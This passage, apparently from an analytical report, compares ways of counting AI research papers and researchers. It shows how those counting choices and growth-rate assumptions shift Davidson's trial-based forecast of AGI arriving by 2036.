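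The OECD's AI observatory, OECD.AI, applies a similar rule to OpenAlex, a free database of more than 245 million research outputs. It counts papers tagged "AI" or "machine learning", according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025). Papers on computer vision, speech recognition or language processing count only if they also carry one of those two tags, and the same condition excludes most statistics and robotics papers. Hung considers the result conservative.

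Unlike the 2014 count, which added whole headings for vision and speech, the OECD rule could exclude a speech paper that describes its method in the language of acoustics but include a nearly identical one that mentions machine learning. The figures also change between downloads as OpenAlex revises its records, and those for 2025 are incomplete because databases take time to index new papers.

### Lists of conferences

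Another approach is to count every paper that selected conferences accept. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) chose it in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* because AI terms appear in so many disciplines that keyword searches bring in a lot of peripheral work. They counted main-track papers at ACL (language), CVPR (vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning). They found 80,814 papers from 2017 to 2025, with the annual count rising from 2,445 to 19,800.

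Under CSET's list of 13 conferences, a paper counts as AI research if it appeared at one of them, whatever its topic. One of the conferences is about the World Wide Web, so the count includes a 2013 study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace. The list has three vision conferences but none devoted to speech, robotics or statistics, so work in those fields counts only when it appears at one of the listed conferences.

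Counting papers from a list of conferences also means accepting the organisers' definition of AI. CSET's list includes the international AI conference that was refusing papers on pattern recognition by 1973, so a count of its papers for that year would leave out pattern recognition researchers. Organisers also decide how many papers to accept, and accepting more raises the total even if nobody new has joined the field.

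### Classifiers trained on labelled papers

Dunham and colleagues defined AI using the subject labels that arXiv's authors and editors give to papers. They counted a paper as AI if it had any of six labels: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems, or robotics. They then trained a neural network, pretrained on scientific text, to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether it had one of these labels. On papers it had not seen, the network reached 83% precision and 85% recall. Schoeberl and colleagues raised these figures to 89% and 87% with a newer model and more examples.

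The test set contained 234,353 papers, of which 37,136 had an AI label. At 87% recall, the classifier found about 32,300 of these and missed 4,800. At 89% precision, it also selected about 4,000 papers that had no AI label. These errors nearly cancel, so the classifier's total of about 36,300 is close to the labeled total, even though it misclassified about 8,800 papers.

The total would be less reliable where AI papers are rarer. The classifier wrongly selected 4,000 test papers, 2% of those without an AI label. At the same rate, it would wrongly add about 1.2 million of the roughly 60 million English-language publications in CSET's full collection, nearly half of the 2.7 million it selected. The real rate is probably lower, because most medical papers are easier to tell apart from AI papers than the mathematics and computer science papers on arXiv are. Nobody has labelled a sample of the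 full collection, so the true figure is unknown.

The six labels cover all of vision and robotics, but only those statistics papers that also carry a machine-learning label. Neither speech nor neural and evolutionary computing has its own label among the six. Only 39% of the 2,942 papers whose main subject was neural and evolutionary computing also carried one of the six labels. The other 1,800 or so went into the data as examples of work that was not AI, which is odd because the field includes part of neural-network research.

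Dunham and colleagues also trained separate classifiers for some of the labels and ran them on Web of Science, which categorizes papers by journal. The robotics classifier selected 91% of papers in the robotics category and 44% of those in automation and control systems. The vision classifier selected 66% of papers in imaging science. No classifier selected more than 19% of papers in acoustics, where much speech research appears, or more than 6% in mathematics. This method therefore counts a far larger share of present-day control engineering as AI than the 1% or 10% considered earlier for statistics and control theory together.

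A classifier trained on English text also misses work in other languages. About 15% of the publications in CSET's collection have no English title or abstract.

### How far the totals differ

Schoeberl and colleagues compared the keyword search, the subject categories, the classifier and a citation method that groups papers that cite each other and counts the whole group if most of it looks like AI. The four methods selected five million different papers in total, but all four agreed on only 595,000 of them, or 12%.

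Other published totals cover different periods, so yearly figures are easier to compare. The growth rates for Bianchini and colleagues and Stanford HAI in the table below come from the first and last years of each series.

| Source and method | Period | Total papers | Average per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban, five conferences | 2017–2025 | 80,814 | 9,000 | 30% |
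| Emerging Technology Observatory, classifier | 2017–2022 | 1.2 million | 200,000 | 17% |
| Bianchini and colleagues, 203 keywords | 2000–2024 | 5.2 million | 208,000 | 12% |
| Hajkowicz and colleagues, 214 phrases | 1960–2021 | 3.1 million | 50,000 | 17% to 2016, then 26% |
| Stanford HAI's *2024 AI Index Report* (2024), CSET data | 2010–2022 | not stated | 88,000 rising to 240,000 | 9% |

The averages understate recent output because the counts grew over time. Hajkowicz and colleagues found that more than half of their papers appeared in the last five years of their period, or over 310,000 a year. The 203-keyword search found about 40,000 papers for 2000 and over 600,000 for 2024. The five conferences accepted 14,399 papers in 2024, so the largest count for that year is more than 40 times the smallest.

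The Emerging Technology Observatory's newer total of about 1.8 million articles from 2019 to 2024 averages about 300,000 a year. Part of the rise from 200,000 a year is growth, and part may come from changes to the underlying database.

Similar totals can include different papers. MUFG's *AI Driving Tech Research Leadership and Innovation* (2025) takes its figures from the 2025 AI Index, which counted 184,000 machine-learning papers for 2023, about three-quarters of all AI papers. That implies a total of about 243,000, close to the previous edition's figure for 2022. But the 2025 edition classed only 5,000 papers (2%) as robotics, while the Emerging Technology Observatory classed 15% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 as robotics.

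### Growth rates and headcounts

The trial count depends on the growth of research, not its size, and estimates of growth also differ. Davidson collected estimates for AI research ranging from 3% to 21% a year and settled on 11%. The 2019 edition of the AI Index put growth in peer-reviewed papers at 11.4% a year, while a later edition, cited by Hajkowicz and colleagues, found an almost twelvefold rise over the 20 years to 2019, or about 13% a year.

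Some of the measured growth comes from the age of the keyword list. Dunham and colleagues found that their 2019 list worked best on papers from 2019 and steadily worse on earlier ones. If a list found 60% of AI papers from 2019 but only 40% of those from 2010, and the true number grew by 10% a year, the count would grow by about 15% a year.

AI vocabulary changes quickly enough to affect counts based on keywords. Gao and Wang (2023), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, found that "deep learning" became common after a long quiet period, while "support vector machine" was popular a decade earlier and has since declined. When they measured the use of AI in other sciences with terms fixed in 2015, the results for the next four years differed substantially from those with up-to-date terms. An old list can also understate growth by missing new work.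 At the five conferences, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword up to 2022, and 3,720 had one in 2025.

The 17% average that Hajkowicz and colleagues give for the years before 2017 may also be too high because they averaged the growth rates of individual years. A number that doubles one year and halves the next has an average growth rate of 25%, even though it ends where it started. There were few early AI papers, so large swings were likely.

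Headcounts avoid some of these problems because they measure people directly, but they depend just as much on where the boundary of AI is drawn. Davidson cites a figure of 22,400 publishing AI researchers in 2019 and an estimate by the Chinese technology company Tencent of 200,000 people in 2017. The larger figure presumably includes many engineers who apply AI and never publish. If ten people worked on AI in 1956, the field had to grow 13% a year to reach 22,400 by 2019, or 18% a year to reach 200,000 by 2017. Growth of 11% would have produced only about 7,200 researchers in 2019.

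A forecaster should not combine a narrow headcount with a broad paper count. Dividing the Emerging Technology Observatory's 200,000 articles a year by 22,400 researchers gives about nine articles each a year, which is implausibly high for an average even before allowing for co-authors. The headcount covers far fewer people than wrote those articles.

### The years before 1980

These sources are weakest for the decades that matter most to the trial count. Most start in 2000 or later, and the CSET series that Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces starts in 2016. The studies by Hajkowicz and colleagues and by Gao and Wang go back to 1960, but both rely on keywords, and early authors such as Newell and Simon often used other words. Older records often have a title but no abstract, which leaves fewer words to search.

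Specialist journals are little help in finding early AI research. Liu and colleagues list 19 leading journals and date only one, *Artificial Intelligence* (1970), before 1987. Much early work appeared as laboratory memos, such as MIT's 1966 summer vision plan. Hajkowicz and colleagues leave such memos out because they include only peer-reviewed books, articles and conference papers.

In their figures, AI's share of computer science papers was 3.7% in 1970, 1.9% in 1980 and 6.9% in 1990. The published totals are not enough to tell whether AI research declined in the 1970s, the rest of computer science grew faster, or researchers described similar work in words that are not on the list.

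The missing papers inflate growth, as an ageing keyword list does. If a database contains a quarter of the AI papers written around 1960 and three-quarters of recent ones, it makes the field's growth look three times larger than it was and adds about 110 failed trials. For the early decades, estimates based on names, projects and budgets are rough but can include people who published little or used other terms.

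### When companies publish less

Papers are also a poor measure of recent effort, because many researchers have moved to companies that have reasons to keep results secret. Hung suggests that this may partly explain the falling American share of AI publications, since company research is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. He cites earlier research that found deep-learning specialists and highly cited researchers were the most likely to leave universities for technology companies. Publication counts may therefore disproportionately miss work by the people whose research matters most.

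Suppose 10,000 academics write two papers each per year, and 2,000 of them join companies where every five researchers publish one paper a year. The yearly total falls 18%, from 20,000 to 16,400, although the same 10,000 people are doing research. If the companies then hire 2,000 researchers from outside this group, effort rises by 20% but the number of papers rises by only about 2%.

Errors can also occur in the other direction. If academics divide their results into more papers, or list more authors on each one, the number of papers per person changes while the amount of work stays the same. OECD.AI divides each paper's credit among its authors when it compares countries, which corrects for longer author lists but not for shorter papers or unpublished work.

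For recent years, staff numbers would be a better basis for estimating research effort than publications if companies released them in enough detail to separate researchers from other employees. A forecaster who switches from papers to staff numbers should compare the two over a period both cover and carry over only the growth rate. Otherwise the change of measure would look like a sudden rise or fall in research.

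## How each choice changes the total, the trial count and the probability

Published estimates of how many people work on AI differ more than tenfold. We can see how much this matters by assuming that ten people worked on AI in 1956 and that the number then grew at a steady rate to one of the published estimates.

For the 22,400 researchers that Davidson cites for 2019, the arithmetic has three steps:

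- The number of researchers rose by a factor of 2,240, which has a natural logarithm of 7.714. Spread over 63 years, that is 0.1224 a year, or compound growth of 13.0%.
- Under steady growth, the total is the rise in staff divided by the yearly rate. That gives (22,400 − 10)/0.1224, or about 183,000 researcher-years.
- The trial count is 7.714 divided by the logarithm of 1.01, which is 0.00995. That gives 775 trials.

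The last step uses the growth in staff in place of the growth in cumulative effort. The two are equal only if research was already growing at 13% before 1956, which implies an earlier stock of about 82 researcher-years. Dividing 183,000 by the ten researcher-years of 1956, rather than by that stock, gives 986 trials, 211 too many.

Applying the same steps to Tencent's 2017 count of 200,000 people gives growth of 17.6% a year, about 1.2 million researcher-years and 995 trials. *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent* (Chen) gives Tencent's worldwide total as about 300,000 people. According to Fudzilla (2017), 200,000 of them worked in various industries and 100,000 were still students. Fudzilla also mentions an independent laboratory's view that only 10,000 people had the skills to lead serious new AI projects.

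| People working on AI | Growth per year since 1956 | Total researcher-years | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 in 2017 | 12.0% | 88,000 | 694 |
| 22,400 in 2019 | 13.0% | 183,000 | 775 |
| 200,000 in 2017 | 17.6% | 1.2 million | 995 |
| 300,000 in 2017 | 18.4% | 1.8 million | 1,036 |

The total in the last row is 20 times the total in the first, but the trial count is only half as large again.

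None of these headcounts is solid. Slashdot's *Tencent Says There Are Only 300,000 AI Engineers Worldwide* quotes The Verge, a technology news site, which called Tencent's numbers speculative and noted that the study barely explained its method. The 22,400 has a clearer meaning. VentureBeat's *Element AI CEO* (2019) gives it as the number of people who wrote at least one paper for a top AI conference in 2018, while Davidson dates it to 2019. Using 2018 lowers the total to 180,000 and leaves the trial count at 775. The conferences covered robotics, computer vision and language processing, so a forecaster who adds vision researchers to this headcount would count them twice.

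### Effort before 1956 and effort after it

A disputed field can leave the ratio of cumulative effort now to cumulative effort in 1956 alone, lower it or raise it.

A forecaster who thinks ten times as many people worked on AI in every year, including the years before 1956, still gets the same number of trials, because a factor applied to every year's effort cancels.

Adding effort from before 1956 lowers the trial count because it raises the starting and present totals by the same amount, which reduces the ratio of present to starting effort. On Davidson's path of 11% annual growth, 90 researcher-years in 1956 become about 134,000 by the end of 2026. Another 810 researcher-years before 1956 would multiply the starting total by ten but barely change the present one. The ratio would fall almost tenfold, and each tenfold fall removes 231 trials.

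Adding effort from after 1956 raises the trial count because it increases the present total but not the starting one. Adding 231 trials this way would take another 1.2 million researcher-years. For small additions, a researcher-year before 1956 has nearly 1,500 times as much effect as one after it, because the present total is nearly 1,500 times the starting one. Any two researcher-years after 1956 have the same effect on the number of failures, whether the work was done in 1960 or 2025.

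### From the trial count to the probability

Davidson's 8% comes from 1,265 virtual failures (his first-trial probability of 1/300 a year, converted to trials of 1% of cumulative effort), 671 real failures by the end of 2020 and 168 future trials:

168 / (1,265 + 671 + 168) = 8.0%

If the future trials stay the same, 231 fewer past trials raise this to 9.0% and 231 more lower it to 7.2%. A tenfold error in the ratio therefore moves the forecast by only about a percentage point, because virtual failures make up most of the denominator. The effect is larger for a forecaster who starts more optimistic. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, there are only 419 virtual failures, and the same changes raise the probability from 13% to 16% or lower it to 11%.

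Future trials affect the probability much more than past trials, because they appear in the numerator as well as the denominator. Adding 168 past trials lowers the probability from 8.0% to 7.4%, while adding 168 future trials raises it to 14.8%.

These figures are as of the end of 2020. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, Davidson's path will contain 734 failures, with 105 trials left before the end of 2036. The probability is then 105/(1,265 + 734 + 105), or 5.0%. Over the 16 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2042, it is 7.7%, so the six extra years of failure account for only 0.3 points of the fall from the 2020 estimate.

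If each growth rate continues, the four headcounts in the table above, from smallest to largest, give probabilities of 5.2%, 5.5%, 6.3% and 6.5% for the same ten years. The larger headcounts give higher probabilities because they imply faster growth after 2026, even though they also imply more failures.

### Growth after 2026

Davidson calculated the probability for several growth rates, each held constant from 1956 to 2036. The table below reproduces his results to within 0.1 percentage points and adds the probabilities as of the end of 2026.

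| Growth per year | Failed trials by end of 2020 | Trials, 2021–2036 | AGI by 2036, seen from end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 190 | 48 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 7% | 435 | 109 | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| 11% | 671 | 168 | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| 16% | 955 | 239 | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| 21% | 1,226 | 307 | 11.0% | 6.8% |

Faster growth has a limited effect because it adds past failures as well as future trials. Under steady growth from 1956 to 2036, the 10 years after 2026 are an eighth of the 80-year period and contain an eighth of all the trials. The probability of AGI by 2036, estimated at the end of 2026, therefore cannot exceed 12.5%, however fast the field grows.

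The choice of growth rate matters even within one source. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report*, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by more than 300% between 1998 and 2018. A fourfold rise over 20 years is 7.2% a year, but Davidson takes an average of 11.4% from the same report. The two rates can differ because "more than 300%" is a minimum, and because an average of yearly rates is higher than the compound rate whenever growth is uneven. At 7.2%, the probability seen from the end of 2026 would be 3.8%.

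The boundary of what counts as AI research affects how fast total effort grows, because growth depends on the ratio of current staff to cumulative effort. Ten people working for a year add 10% to a total of 100 researcher-years, but only 1% to a total of 1,000. An old, slowly growing field therefore produces few trials a year, even if it is large.

Davidson compares two histories in a footnote. In one, research grows by 16% a year from 1956 to 2036. In the other, it grows by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% afterwards. The slower start gives 671 failures instead of 955. It also makes the staff of 2020 a smaller fraction of the cumulative total, so the next 16 years contain 207 trials instead of 239. The two effects nearly cancel at a first-trial probability of 1/300, and both histories give a probability of 9.7%.

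A narrow boundary can produce faster growth than a wide one. Suppose the projects that openly aimed at AGI grew steadily from ten people in 1956 to 1,000 in 2020, then to 20,000 by 2026 as large companies adopted the goal, and stayed at that size. These figures are invented but compatible with the project surveys. The total by the end of 2026 would be 52,000 researcher-years, well under half of Davidson's. Yet the probability of AGI by 2036 would be 7.9%, compared with 5.0% on his path, because 20,000 people would multiply the small total almost fivefold in ten years. If most of the 20,000 were doing the same work before their companies announced the goal, the extra 2.9 percentage points reflect a change in how that work is described.

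Counts that depend on how people describe themselves have the same weakness. VentureBeat also reports that the number of people describing themselves as AI professionals on LinkedIn rose 66% in about a year, from 22,000 to more than 36,000. The number of conference authors rose 19% between 2017 and 2018. Element AI (2019), which counted those authors, found a 36% rise from 2015 to 2018, or 10.8% a year, which is close to Davidson's rate.

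Research has probably grown faster than 11% a year since 2020, but how much faster depends on the measure. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, a rise of 23% a year. The acceptance rate also rose from 21.6% to 25.6%, so submissions grew by only about 16% a year.

Suppose the number of AI researchers has grown by 20% a year since 2020. By the end of 2026 there would be 750 failures instead of 734, which hardly matters. The forecast then depends on what happens next:

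- If growth continues at 20% until 2036, the probability is 7.6%.
- If it falls back to 11%, the probability is 5.9%.
- If the number of researchers stops growing altogether, the probability is 4.1%.

Very fast growth cannot last. Davidson calculates that 22,000 researchers growing by 12.9% a year would become 360 million by 2100, about 5% of today's world population. Broad headcounts would reach a limit sooner. A 2017 headcount of 200,000 growing by 17.6% a year would reach 4.4 million by 2036. The broad headcount raises the forecast only as long as its fast growth continues. If growth instead fell after 2026 to 4.3%, the rate of an ordinary field, the probability would drop from 6.3% to 4.4%.

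### One researcher-year as one trial

Davidson rejects this definition, under which the size of the total matters directly. But anyone who compares total effort on AI with the effort an ambitious technology usually takes is using something close to it.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there was an even chance that AGI would take less than a million researcher-years. With one virtual success, this prior is equivalent to a million virtual failures. If researchers have already spent 500,000 researcher-years and will spend another 500,000 by a given date, the chance of AGI by then is 500,000/(1,000,000 + 500,000 + 500,000), or 25%.

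If a broader boundary multiplies both past and future effort by ten, the chance becomes 5 million/(1 million + 5 million + 5 million), or 45%. If each trial were instead defined as 1% of cumulative effort, the same change would not affect the chance. With the original trials, if the boundary adds only past effort, so that 5 million researcher-years have passed without success and 500,000 are still to come, the chance falls to 7.7%. If it adds only future effort, the chance rises to 77%.

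The forecaster may also need to change the requirement. If the estimate of a million came from the history of other technologies, and the wider boundary would also multiply those technologies' totals by ten, the requirement should be 10 million. The chance is then 5 million/(10 million + 5 million + 5 million), which is again 25%. If the million came from a judgement about how much work AGI needs from people of a particular kind, counting other people's work toward it is a mistake, and rescaling the requirement doesn't correct it.

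Davidson suggests collecting data on how many researcher-years other ambitious goals took. That would give the requirement some basis, as long as the data and the count for AI used the same boundary for what counts as research.

### The disputed fields together

The table below adds each disputed field to Davidson's path for AI. It uses these assumptions:

- Cybernetics adds 210 researcher-years before 1956.
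- One hypothetical Soviet institute adds 18,000 between 1962 and 1980.
- Neural-network research before 1991 adds 5,000, near the middle of the estimated range.
- Statistics and control theory have an average of 20,000 researchers. The 1% row also gives credit for work before 1956 and assumes growth of 4.3% a year. The 10% and 100% rows count only later work by a constant staff.
- Vision, speech and the other neighbouring fields equal AI's own effort in every year they count.
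- NVIDIA's engineers add 153,000 engineer-years up to January 2026 and 50,000 a year from then on.
- AI agents either speed up human researchers by 20% from 2026, or count hour for hour, with two agents running around the clock for each researcher.

Both probabilities are for AGI by the end of 2036, estimated as of the end of 2026. The last column treats each researcher-year as a trial and sets the requirement at a million researcher-years.

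| Effort counted | Total by end of 2026 | Failed trials | Trials, 2027–2036 | Probability, 1% trials | Probability, researcher-year trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 134,000 | 734 | 105 | 5.0% | 18% |
| + cybernetics | 134,000 | 613 | 105 | 5.3% | 18% |
| + Soviet institute | 152,000 | 747 | 97 | 4.6% | 18% |
| + early neural networks | 139,000 | 738 | 103 | 4.9% | 18% |
| + statistics and control, 1% | 150,000 | 508 | 100 | 5.3% | 18% |
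| + statistics and control, 10% | 266,000 | 803 | 70 | 3.3% | 17% |
| + statistics and control, 100% | 1.45 million | 974 | 27 | 1.2% | 15% |
| + vision and speech, throughout | 268,000 | 734 | 105 | 5.0% | 28% |
| + vision and speech, after 2012 | 237,000 | 791 | 113 | 5.2% | 28% |
| + NVIDIA's engineers | 337,000 | 827 | 117 | 5.3% | 36% |
| + agents, 20% speed-up | 137,000 | 736 | 116 | 5.5% | 21% |
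| + agents, hour for hour | 250,000 | 797 | 237 | 10.3% | 66% |
| Several together | 295,000 | 548 | 112 | 5.8% | 32% |

The last row combines cybernetics, early neural networks, 1% of statistics and control theory, vision and speech throughout, and the 20% speed-up from agents. Together, these choices more than double the total and reduce the trial count by 186, but they raise the probability by less than one percentage point.

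The starting path is doubtful because it implies only about 3,100 researcher-years by the end of 1990, while the estimate based on publication growth was 24,400 for work called AI. Using the larger figure for the period through 1990, without changing later years, would lower the probability from 5.0% to 4.5%.

When each trial is a 1% rise in cumulative effort, the choices that change the ratio of current staff to past effort matter most. Giving full credit to statistics and control theory makes the total so large that the next ten years contain only 27 trials, while counting agents hour for hour raises the number to 237. Counting cybernetics and giving early credit to statistics each remove more than a hundred failures but raise the probability by only 0.3 points. Including vision and speech throughout, rather than leaving them out, is a much larger change but has no effect.

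When each researcher-year is a trial, work before 1956 hardly matters, because it adds only 210 researcher-years to a requirement of a million. The forecast depends on how many people will work on AI over the next decade, so including vision and speech raises it from 18% to 28%, and including NVIDIA's engineers doubles it. Both increases assume that the requirement stays at a million. That is hard to defend when counting chip engineers, because builders of other technologies also relied on engineers outside their own field.

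If the trial is instead a 1% rise in the number of researchers within a single year, counting ten times as many people adds 231 trials to every year. The proportional effect is larger in the early years. On Davidson's path, the number of trials nearly doubles in 1957, from about 241 to 472, but rises by only about a quarter in 2026, from 954 to 1,186.

Who counts as a researcher doesn't affect trials measured in calendar years, which give 2.6% for the same ten years. It affects computing trials only through the exchange rate between research and computing. Davidson gives the researcher-year forecast a starting weight of 30%, so the difference between the 3.3% and 5.8% rows changes his combined estimate by only about three-quarters of a percentage point.

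Two of Davidson's other inputs affect the probability more than most of the disputed fields do. When only AI is counted, changing the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/100 raises the result from 5.0% to 8.3%, and changing it to 1/1000 lowers the result to 2.1%. Davidson also tried 8.6% instead of 4.3% as the growth rate of an ordinary field, because some of the fields he drew on had grown that fast. That lowers the result from 5.0% to 3.2%, about as much as giving statistics and control theory 10% credit.
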